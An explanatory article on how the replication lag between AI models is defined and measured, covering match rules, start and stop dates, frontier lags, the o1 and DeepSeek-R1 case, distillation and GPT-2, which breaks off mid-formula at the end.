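# How to define and measure the replication lag of an AI model

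## What is a replication lag, and why does anyone measure it?

A replication lag is the time between one developer's AI model and the first model from another developer that counts as its equal. People usually quote it in months, and usually to compare models that anyone can download with models that run only on their developer's servers. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that works through intermediate steps before answering, on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model that matched several of o1-preview's scores on standard tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyses 17 such tests, puts this lag at about 4.3 months (130 days).

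The subtraction is trivial. Choosing the two dates is not, and it takes a few definitions to see why.

### Weights, benchmarks and compute

The models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of these weights using examples. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model, so the weights are what a developer keeps private or releases.

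The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so an outsider could in principle repeat the training. Few developers release that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe, though it mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* requires the code and information about the data before weights qualify as open source, but most published lags count a model as open if its weights can be downloaded.

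A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions with known answers or programming jobs that a computer can check. Benchmarks are the usual way to decide whether two models are equal, but Bengio and colleagues warn that the results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because benchmarks leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Two models with the same score may therefore differ a good deal in daily use.

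Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Cottier's *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, speculatively estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, from August 2025, which is about 200 times as much. Some analysts use compute to identify comparable models, although it is an input to training and not a measure of the result, as a benchmark score is. Cottier did so but called compute a flawed proxy, because a developer can waste any amount of it.

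### From two dates to a number

The definition fits on one line:

lag = stop date − start date

The start date is the release date of the target, the model to be matched. The stop date is the release date of the first follower that satisfies the match rule, the stated condition for counting a follower as equal. A follower that narrowly fails the rule does not end the lag, and a better model released after the first match does not change it.

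In an invented example, a closed model called Alder scores 70 on a test, and three models from other developers follow in the same year.

| Model | Access | Score | Announced | Available to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (target) | Closed | 70 | 1 January | 1 March |
| Birch | Closed | 71 | 1 April | 1 April |
| Cedar | Open-weight | 69 | 1 June | 1 July |
| Dogwood | Open-weight | 74 | 1 October | 1 November |

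If a model from any developer counts as a match, and it must score at least 70, the first match is Birch. The lag is then three months between announcements but one month between availability dates, because Alder's developer waited two months before letting anyone use the model. If only an open-weight model counts, the first match is Dogwood, and the lag is nine months by announcement or eight by availability. If the match rule accepts any score within two points of the target, Cedar becomes the first open-weight match, and the lag falls to five months by announcement or four by availability. An analyst who measures from Alder's announcement to the date Dogwood's weights go online gets ten months.

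So the same four models yield lags from one month to ten, and nobody has made a mistake.

GPT-3's replication lag also depends on what counts as replication. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a summary of case studies from 2022, Ben Cottier counts seven months from GPT-3's publication in May 2020 until DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher. An openly released equal took 23 months. This was OPT-175B, which Meta built as an explicit replica of GPT-3, though researchers needed approval to download it. The lag is longer still if the model must be uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and anyone on the internet must be able to download it immediately. In November 2022, 30 months after GPT-3's publication, Cottier was 90% confident that no such model existed.

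### One model, or a whole frontier

The lags described so far are each measured from a single named target. Most of the figures that circulated in 2025 and 2026 are frontier lags, which compare two groups of models. A group's frontier is the best score any of its models has reached by a given date. On a chart it looks like a staircase, with a step up at each new record. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* plots one staircase for closed models and another for open-weight models, and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between them.

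To measure a frontier lag, the analyst starts with the follower and looks back in time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the gap as D − T, where D is the release date of an open-weight model that beat every earlier one, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model matched or exceeded its score.

In the invented example, going by availability, Cedar leads the open-weight group on 1 July with a score of 69. The first closed model at that level was Alder, on 1 March, so the frontier lag is four months. By 1 September the lag is six months, although no new model has come out since July. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a real example. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model and its score had not changed.

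A model's frontier lag can differ widely from its lag behind a named model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was the first open model to match the original GPT-4, about 16 months after GPT-4's release, according to a TIME report on a study by Epoch AI. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind the frontier. The figures are compatible because, on Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 scored higher than the original GPT-4, at a level that closed models had first reached 71 days earlier.

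The score gap is a separate measure, the difference in points between two frontiers on the same date. In the invented case, the score gap is two points on 1 July (Birch's 71 against Cedar's 69) and still two on 1 September, while the lag grows from four months to six. Epoch AI reports both measures. In October 2025, it reported a lag of three months and a score gap of about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that it fits to scores from many benchmarks. In May 2026, its average for the year so far was four months, or 8 points.

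Converting a gap in points into months depends on how fast the leaders improve. A gap of 8 points equals four months if the leading group gains two points a month, and eight months if it gains one. Even that is rough, because real frontiers rise in jumps. A frontier lag can also look short just after the leaders have pulled away. By yaroslavvb's calculation, the best open-weight model in June 2026 was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and its score of 51 on a composite index matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, but that nine-point gap doesn't affect the 3.4-month lag, which depends only on when closed models first reached 51.

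### What people use the number for

One use of a replication lag is to judge how much a publication helps rivals. If they would soon have reached the same result unaided, a developer gains little by holding back a paper or a set of weights. The relevant lag is the hypothetical time rivals would have needed if the developer had published nothing. Gopher's seven-month lag doesn't measure this, because DeepMind could read OpenAI's paper. Cottier estimated that without the papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws (the regularities that link a model's size, data and compute to its performance), another developer would have needed about six months to find either one. The 90% interval ran from one to 18 months, wide enough to support quite different publication policies.

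The wait also depends on who is waiting. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the time until a given actor gets an adequate substitute by any route, including theft, a rival's release or independent development. If substitutes arrive at a constant rate λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's baseline λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. An immediate release would therefore have helped defenders more, if both groups can make equal use of the model. These rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. The conclusion also leaves out opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route to the capability and for whom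 a public release would make a large difference.

A second use is to estimate how long defenders have before a dangerous capability is freely downloadable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the lag this way. It notes that a developer can monitor a closed model, ban users or withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options once the weights are public. It found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and one from just under seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, compared a later model, GLM-5.3, with the closed frontier in October 2026 and found a similar lag.

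Defenders want to know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed one. But a frontier lag measures how long ago closed models first reached the level that open-weight models have now, and the next wait may be longer or shorter. AISI says that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

A model's release date can also differ from the date on which an attack or a defence becomes practical. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, but it recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run the model, which rules out most small organisations. Commey therefore distinguishes between the release-date lag, the time an actor needs to obtain a substitute, and the time until a working attack or defence is in place.

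The third use is comparing companies or countries. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* applies its method to OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which sell closed models. Raschka compares the best open-weight models from China and the United States. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American model, was 177 days behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 against American closed models and judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest of them.

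The open-closed lag overlaps heavily with the lag between China and the United States, but they are not the same. Alibaba offers some of its strongest Qwen models only through an API, and Google and Amazon publish weights. A lag between countries has to count each country's closed models, and an open-closed lag has to count open-weight models from everywhere. When *How far behind are open models* reran its analysis with Chinese open-weight models alone, the results barely changed for the period since July 2024, but the lag before then was notably longer.

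### The choices behind every estimate

A number that suits one of these purposes can mislead for another, and the estimates of the open-closed lag that appeared in 2025 and 2026 run from about two months to about ten. Epoch AI's 2024 study had gone higher: about a year overall, as TIME reported, and roughly 5 to 22 months depending on the task, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later figures of three, four, about seven, and six to seven months, all from the twelve months to October 2026. Each such figure depends on five choices, whether or not its publisher spells them out:

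- What counts as a match? A follower may have to reach the target's score or only come close to it. Cottier's definition of replication allowed a 2% difference in performance but also required an identical architecture.
- Which dates start and stop the clock? Announcement, hosted access and downloadable weights can be far apart. For the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Commey counts 264 days between the announcement and the weights.
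- Which tests decide? *How far behind are open models* found a lag of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not openly available.
- How do many scores become one lag? Epoch AI merges benchmarks into one scale and then looks for matches on it. *How far behind are open models* looks for matches on each benchmark separately and fits a trend through the resulting lags.
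- Which groups does the estimate compare? They may be open-weight and closed models, two countries or two companies, and somebody has to decide whether unreleased models count. Raschka uses only publicly available ones, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

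## What counts as having reproduced a model?

People say that a developer has "reproduced" or "replicated" a model after any of at least six different achievements, each of which amounts to a different match rule.

| Grade | The follower counts if… | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe rerun | its developer repeats the target's training with the published data, code and settings, and gets the same scores within a stated tolerance | The settings are public but the data are not |
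| Same size and design | its developer builds it from scratch with the target's architecture and number of weights, and it scores about as well | The design is similar but the score is clearly lower |
| General match | it reaches the target's scores on a broad, stated set of tests, by any route | It is ahead on half the tests and behind on the other half |
| Domain match | it reaches the target's score in one stated field | The test has only 30 questions |
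| Small-scale method | its developer applies the target's training method to a much smaller model and gets the same characteristic behaviour | The behaviour appears, but a different method produced it |
| Fully open equivalent | it achieves a general or domain match, and its developer releases the weights, training data and training code | The fine-tuning data are open but the data behind the underlying model are not |

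The grades aren't cumulative, because a small experiment can show that a team understands a method even if its model is useless for most purposes, and a developer can achieve a general match without knowing how the target model works. OpenAI's o1 is a convenient test case because many developers publicly tried to follow it within a few months.

### What OpenAI kept to itself

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 and o1-preview on 12 September, and OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December. Both models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

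Little else about the training is public. OpenAI does not show users the raw chain of thought, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the training data only by broad type: public, licensed and in-house. It gives no recipe to rerun or size to copy. For o1, the first two grades therefore have no measurable lag, because no follower could show that it had met their conditions.

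DeepSeek disclosed much more about R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of training, the reward rules and many of the settings. Outsiders still could not simply rerun the training. *Open R1* (2025), a public project to rebuild R1, expected to need new large-scale datasets for maths, reasoning and code. Its three steps were to match one of the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, replicate the reinforcement learning, and then take a model through the whole multi-stage process. The project completed the first step on 26 May 2025, 126 days after R1's release, and its page marks no other step as complete. The resulting model, *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, replicates the reasoning of a 7-billion-weight model derived from R1, which itself has 671 billion weights.

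RoseTTAFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a hard case for the same-design rule. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team built it within seven months of the release of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, knowing the broad architecture but not the details. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90%. Epoch AI calls that "pretty close", but RoseTTAFold would not count as a replication under the 2% tolerance in Cottier's definition.

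### Matching o1's scores

The remaining grades are easier to check because scores are public. The table below gives percentage scores on three tests. AIME 2024 is an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems, MATH is a set of competition problems of varying difficulty, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Access | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
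| o1-preview | Closed | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 (version of 17 December 2024) | Closed | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 |
| QwQ-32B-preview | Open-weight | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| s1-32B | Open-weight | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| K2-V2 70B | Fully open | 78.4 | 94.5 | 64.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Fully open | 80.6 | 96.2 | 57.5 |

Every follower in the table beat o1-preview on both maths tests, and none reached it on the science test.

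R1 is the obvious candidate for a general match. Guo and colleagues compared it with the December version of o1 on ten tests for which they had scores for both. R1 scored higher on five and lower on five. It trailed by less than 2% on two tests, general knowledge and competitive programming, so with a 2% tolerance it matches o1 on seven of the ten. The other three gaps were larger: 71.5 against 75.7 on GPQA Diamond, 53.3 against 61.7 on a code-editing test, and 30.1 against 47.0 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Human voters saw less of a difference, and four days after its release R1 shared first place with o1 in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers.

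If matching a model on most tests counts as reproducing it, R1 reproduced o1-preview in 130 days and o1 in 46. R1 reproduced neither if it has to match them on every test, since o1-preview also scored higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA.

The target's reported score also varies. Guo and colleagues took o1's results from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China. *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* (OpenAI, 2024) lists o1-preview at 42.0 on AIME, down from 44.6 in September. The gap is much larger on GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI's *o1-preview* lists 50% and OpenAI reported 73.3%. Every follower in the table passes the science test too if the lower figure is the target, but that comparison mixes scores from different testers, so it's weak evidence of a match.

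Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B-preview matched o1-preview in maths before R1 did, beating it on AIME and MATH. It was released in 2024, so the lag for a domain match in maths was at most 110 days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model with 34% reduced error rate* reported in December 2024 that reasoning models from Alibaba and DeepSeek were already passing o1-preview in some respects.

When a test is small, a few problems can decide whether one model matches another. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *s1* that their model exceeds o1-preview on competition maths by up to 27%. On AIME, that means their model solved 17 of 30 problems, while o1-preview solved about 13 on average. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which already scored 84.0 on MATH, only 1.5 points below o1-preview.

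### Reproducing the method in miniature

DeepSeek first tried its method on a model called R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each answer a reward r, based on whether it was correct and in the required format, and then computed its advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the 16 answers) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

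Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check its own work.

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its instructions include an example with a 3-billion-weight model on two graphics processors. Its suggested citation is dated 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* called this a replication of R1 for under $30, but Pan had claimed only to have reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". The result doesn't show that the small model could do anything else R1 does.

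TinyZero counts as a reproduction of o1's method only if OpenAI trained o1 in roughly the same way, and nobody outside OpenAI can check that.

s1 reproduced o1's behaviour without the method. OpenAI had shown that o1's accuracy rises as it spends longer thinking, and Muennighoff and colleagues wrote that no earlier attempt had openly replicated this clearly. They used no reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned (trained further) the Qwen model on 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Whenever the model tried to stop thinking, they could suppress the stop signal and add the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its answer. This raised its AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7, after which further extensions stopped helping. A strict reading of the small-scale grade excludes s1, because its authors got the behaviour by another route.

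### The wait for a fully open equivalent

By the definition used here, s1 and OpenR1-Distill-7B are not fully open, because both are built on Qwen models whose training data Alibaba has not published. Muennighoff and colleagues call s1 fully open because they released its weights, reasoning data and code.

The first clear candidates among fully open models arrived in late 2025. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every stage of their model, from the raw training text to the intermediate checkpoints. On maths, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B easily beat o1-preview and either beat the December o1 or came within 2% of it. It was released in December 2025, about 15 months after o1-preview and 12 after o1. Counting from an earlier version, Olmo 3 Think, might shorten both lags by a few weeks. The other candidate in their comparison, LLM360's K2-V2, did better than Olmo on science,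 but its 64.0 on GPQA Diamond was still nine points below OpenAI's figure for o1-preview. Older fully open models scored far lower on maths, with OLMo 2 getting 4.6 on AIME and the Swiss model Apertus 0.3.

Training time accounts for little of the replication lag. Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation, and the processor time cost an estimated $2.75 million. Ettinger and colleagues note that those 56 days were mostly spent applying a recipe they had already worked out, and don't include the research behind it.

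The following table collects the lags for o1, with "open gap" where no follower had yet met the rule.

| Match rule | First follower | Lag from o1-preview | Lag from o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe rerun | None possible | Undefined | Undefined |
| Same size and design | None verifiable | Undefined | Undefined |
| General match, most tests within 2% | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | 46 days |
| General match, every test | Not R1 | Open gap in January 2025 | Open gap in January 2025 |
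| Domain match, maths | QwQ-32B-preview for o1-preview, R1 for o1 | At most 110 days | 46 days |
| Small-scale method, if o1's resembles R1-Zero's | TinyZero | 134 days | 50 days |
| Fully open, maths within 2% | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | About 15 months | About 12 months |
| Fully open, maths and science | None by December 2025 | Open gap | Open gap |

The science entries use OpenAI's own scores. With Epoch AI's lower GPQA Diamond score for o1-preview instead, the last gap in that column would close at about 15 months.

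### Does distillation reproduce a model or copy it?

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. According to Epoch AI, the word originally applied only when the smaller model learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. Someone who can only buy text through an API gets less information, but training on text alone can still transfer much of the teacher's ability. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 800,000 examples and got 72.6 on AIME, against R1's 79.8. Less ability transfers to smaller students. Their 7-billion-weight version scored 55.5, and their 1.5-billion-weight version scored 28.9.

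Whether a model trained on another model's outputs counts as a copy depends on which model it is compared with. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on 1,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and it came close to Gemini on AIME, scoring 56.7 against 60.0. In that comparison, s1 is a copy of a skill. It copied nothing directly from o1, but it doesn't show that its developers could have produced the skill without a stronger model to learn from.

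R1 is harder to classify. DeepSeek could not train on o1's raw chain of thought because OpenAI hid it. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they added none on purpose. The reinforcement learning was DeepSeek's own work, so "reproduced, with some indirect help" seems a fair description. The same problem arises with fully open models. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3's training included distillation.

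By 2026 this had become a political dispute. Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 stated that models from unauthorised distillation do not "replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. If a distilled model outperforms the original in some field, the original's outputs can't fully explain the distilled model's performance there.

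How much time distillation saves is a separate question, and the available estimates measure compute instead. Epoch AI found that distilling R1 into Qwen models reduced the training compute needed by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA Diamond. It guesses, with low confidence, that the saving is also several-fold across a broad range of skills, partly because Olmo 3 rivalled open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. It doubts that this is enough to make up for a rival having ten times the compute.

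Converting a compute saving into months requires an assumption about how fast compute grows. If a developer's compute doubled every six months, and compute were its only constraint, a fourfold saving would save it a year. But compute is not the only constraint. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 278 hours together, or less than 12 of the 130 days between o1-preview and R1, so replacing them with distillation would have saved less than 12 days of machine time. Any larger saving would have to come from avoiding failed experiments, and the published accounts don't include figures for those.

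In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) attributes a large part of the open models' pace to constant distillation of the best closed models. Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading developer jumps ahead and the others reverse-engineer the advance, with distillation speeding them up. Neither separates distillation's effect on the lag from that of other factors. That would require comparing two similar developers, only one of which had access to the target's outputs, and it would probably be hard to find a developer willing to go without them.

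### Know-how or access

The case for strict definitions is that they isolate know-how. When a score comes from a better starting model, as with s1 on MATH, or from a stronger teacher, the lag reveals little about how long the original idea took to spread. But outsiders often can't observe know-how. Epoch AI reports a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, the idea reached a rival long before the public got R1, after a wait of 130 days, and no published score would have revealed the shorter lag.

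Loose definitions track what people can use. In January 2025, people could download a model for competition maths, but not one that answered factual questions reliably. Those who wanted a model for maths had no reason to care whether DeepSeek's methods resembled OpenAI's. The lag still varies by field. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, compared with its general figure of four months. A domain match in the relevant field is the better rule for measuring when a capability becomes available, and distilled models should count.

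The public includes researchers, some of whom need more than a model's weights. Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3 so that others could trace its reasoning back to the training data, which nobody outside DeepSeek can do with R1. Researchers who need this waited about 15 months after o1-preview, even if we count only maths.

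## When does the clock start, and when does it stop?

Even with the match rule settled, a lag needs two dates, and every model offers several. The clock could start at any of these:

- the end of training, when the developer first has the finished model
- the announcement or paper, when rivals learn what the model can do and perhaps how it works
- limited access, when selected partners can use it
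- general release, when any customer can use it through an app or an API
- the release of the weights, if the developer ever releases them

A follower goes through the same stages, so the clock could stop at its announcement, its API launch or the release of its weights. The clock could also stop when an independent test confirms the follower's score, or when a matching model appears that is small enough for a consumer graphics card.

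Even "release date" is ambiguous when a developer updates a model under the same name. Epoch AI keeps one column for the date a model was first published and another for the release of the exact version. For OpenAI's o1 these are 5 and 17 December 2024. The 46-day lag between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 starts on 5 December, but the o1 scores in that comparison belong to the version of 17 December. Counting from the later date gives 34 days. (For o3, OpenAI's next model in the series, the two dates are almost four months apart.)

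### GPT-2's negative lag

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion weights, and released smaller versions first. In August, two master's students at Brown University and their supervisors released a model of the same size. OpenAI published the weights of its largest version in November.

The lag is about six months if the clock starts at OpenAI's announcement, and minus two to three months if it starts at the release of OpenAI's weights, because the copy came out first. A negative lag is a valid result. Here it means that anyone could download a substitute during the last two or three of the almost nine months that OpenAI withheld the weights.

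Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced their copy before OpenAI released the largest version of its model. They wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI had released a 774-million-weight version but not the largest one. Commey counts 264 days from OpenAI's announcement in mid-February to the release of the weights, which puts the release in early November. An anniversary post by codelion, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also gives November.

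It is less certain whether the copy was good enough to stop the clock. Gokaslan and colleagues did not have OpenAI's training data, so they rebuilt it from a description. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, but OpenAI had published few details of how it cleaned the text. They dropped every document shorter than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and later found that OpenAI's published sample included much shorter ones. They also adapted the code of another language model, Grover, and kept most of its training settings. They tried several times to get clarification from GPT-2's developers, without success.

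The OpenGPT-2 researchers reported "similar perplexities over most datasets". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They gave no tolerance for "similar", and "most" allows that the copy did worse on some datasets. OpenGPT-2 therefore doesn't count as a rerun of the original recipe, but it roughly counts as a model of the same size and design. Anyone who requires a match on every dataset can't stop the clock in August.

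Those were also the developers' own measurements. The developer of another GPT-2 copy admitted in *Addendum* that the model was not identical to OpenAI's and that its published metrics were flawed, partly because training and evaluation data had been mixed. An analyst who had stopped the clock at that developer's first announcement would have had to restart it. Waiting for an independent test avoids this problem, but the measured lag then depends on how soon someone runs one.

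Gokaslan and colleagues also argued that OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 only worked if the model was hard to replicate. They were students with no previous experience of language modelling, and they put the training cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. The announcement is the right start date for that argument, since it's when outsiders learned there was something to copy.

### The months before release

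Most published lags are measured from the original model's release, but its developer has the model earlier. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it in March 2023, which puts the end of training in early August 2022. Llama 3.1 405B's lag behind GPT-4 is about 16 months if the clock starts at GPT-4's release and about 23 months if it starts at the end of GPT-4's training.

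That longer figure isn't a fair measure of how far Meta was behind OpenAI, because Meta must also have finished training Llama some time before releasing it. Write L and F for the dates on which the leader and the follower finish training, and w(L) and w(F) for the time each then waits before release. The lag between release dates is

release lag = (F − L) + w(F) − w(L)

If both developers wait equally long between training and release, the lag between their release dates equals the lag between their training runs. If the leader waits 218 days and the follower waits 60, the release lag is 158 days shorter than the training lag. Outsiders rarely know how long either developer waited.

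SemiAnalysis gives a second figure, 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable, based on the assumption that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026. If it finished a month earlier, the wait was about 145 days.

SemiAnalysis cited both figures to answer an objection to its finding that open models caught up faster in each successive period. A sceptic could say that the latest lag only looks short because Anthropic and OpenAI now spend longer on safety testing than their Chinese rivals do. SemiAnalysis replied that long waits are not new. If 218 and 114 days were typical of their times, the leaders' waits have shrunk, and using release dates distorts the lag less than it used to. But two models are weak evidence for that, and SemiAnalysis measured its latest lags from two other models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

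The end of training can be hard to date, even for the developer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows the main run on large amounts of text. The main run must have ended before K3 came out in July 2026, but the post-training that produced K3.1 Pro's scores may have continued until shortly before its own launch in October. GLM-5.3 likewise has the same base model as GLM-5.2, as Xu reports in *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3*.

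Models that are never released distort a frontier lag more than delayed releases do. Suppose the best public closed model scores 70 in January. In March its developer releases one that scores 80, and in September an open-weight model reaches 75. The frontier lag in September is six months, because closed models passed 75 in March. If the developer had kept the 80-point model private, the open-weight model would have beaten every public closed model and the lag would have been zero, even though both developers' abilities would have been the same.

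Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may understate the true gap, partly because it can include only models with enough public benchmark results, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models, whether for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch AI's data include one such case, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician from May 2026, whose access is labelled "Unreleased" and which has no ECI score.

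A company choosing a model to build on can ignore any model it can't buy or download. But a government that wants to know how far ahead the leading developers are also needs to consider unreleased models. It should treat a lag based on public models as a lower bound unless it knows that the followers are holding back just as much.

### Weights that come after the launch

The stop date moves too. In 2026, Chinese developers repeatedly launched a model as a product and released its weights later.

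| Model | Launch | Weights | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Planned for about 28 August | About 14 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days |

The wait for Kimi K3's weights was short and ended on a publicly known date. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) showed a countdown to 27 July, and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, confirms that Moonshot published the weights that day. But some people counted the model as open from the start. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), dated 18 July, called K3 "the world's largest open-source model" nine days before anyone could download it.

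Z.ai had a different reason to wait. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners because of the model's hacking skills. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". For anyone defending a network, the launch gave advance notice of the weights' release, which was the date to prepare for.

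Trackers don't always distinguish between the date a model launches and the date its weights are released. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists 16 June 2026 as the release date of GLM-5.2 and 14 August as that of GLM-5.3. Z.ai put GLM-5.2's weights online on the first date, but only launched GLM-5.3 on the second. Using both dates to measure lag makes GLM-5.3 look about two weeks quicker relative to GLM-5.2 than it would if both models were dated the same way.

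The choice of stopping date changes the published lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI offered the model through its apps and API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were out. Raschka gives a lag of 64 days, measured to 4 November, which implies that closed models reached K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September. Stopping the clock at the API launch instead gives 52 days. The 12-day difference is almost a fifth of the 64-day lag, though it would be a minor correction to a lag of four months.

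An independent score for K3.1 Pro also came before the weights. On launch day, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already given it 55 points on its index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. At that point, testers could reach the model only through Moonshot's own service. A careful analyst would repeat the test on the downloaded weights before treating them as the same model that Moonshot hosted.

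By the definitions used here, K3.1 Pro was a closed model for its first 12 days. The clock for an open-closed lag should therefore stop only when the weights are online, however firmly they have been promised. Mozilla's chart of the ten highest-scoring models on 1 September 2026 sensibly has a separate category for "Weights promised, not shipped", which includes such models without counting them as open.

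### Running the model at home

Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 49 of them just to hold the weights.

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* estimated how long it takes before a model that fits on one such card matches the best models of any size. Epoch AI first worked out the largest model that would fit:

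memory needed = weights + working memory for the text + overhead

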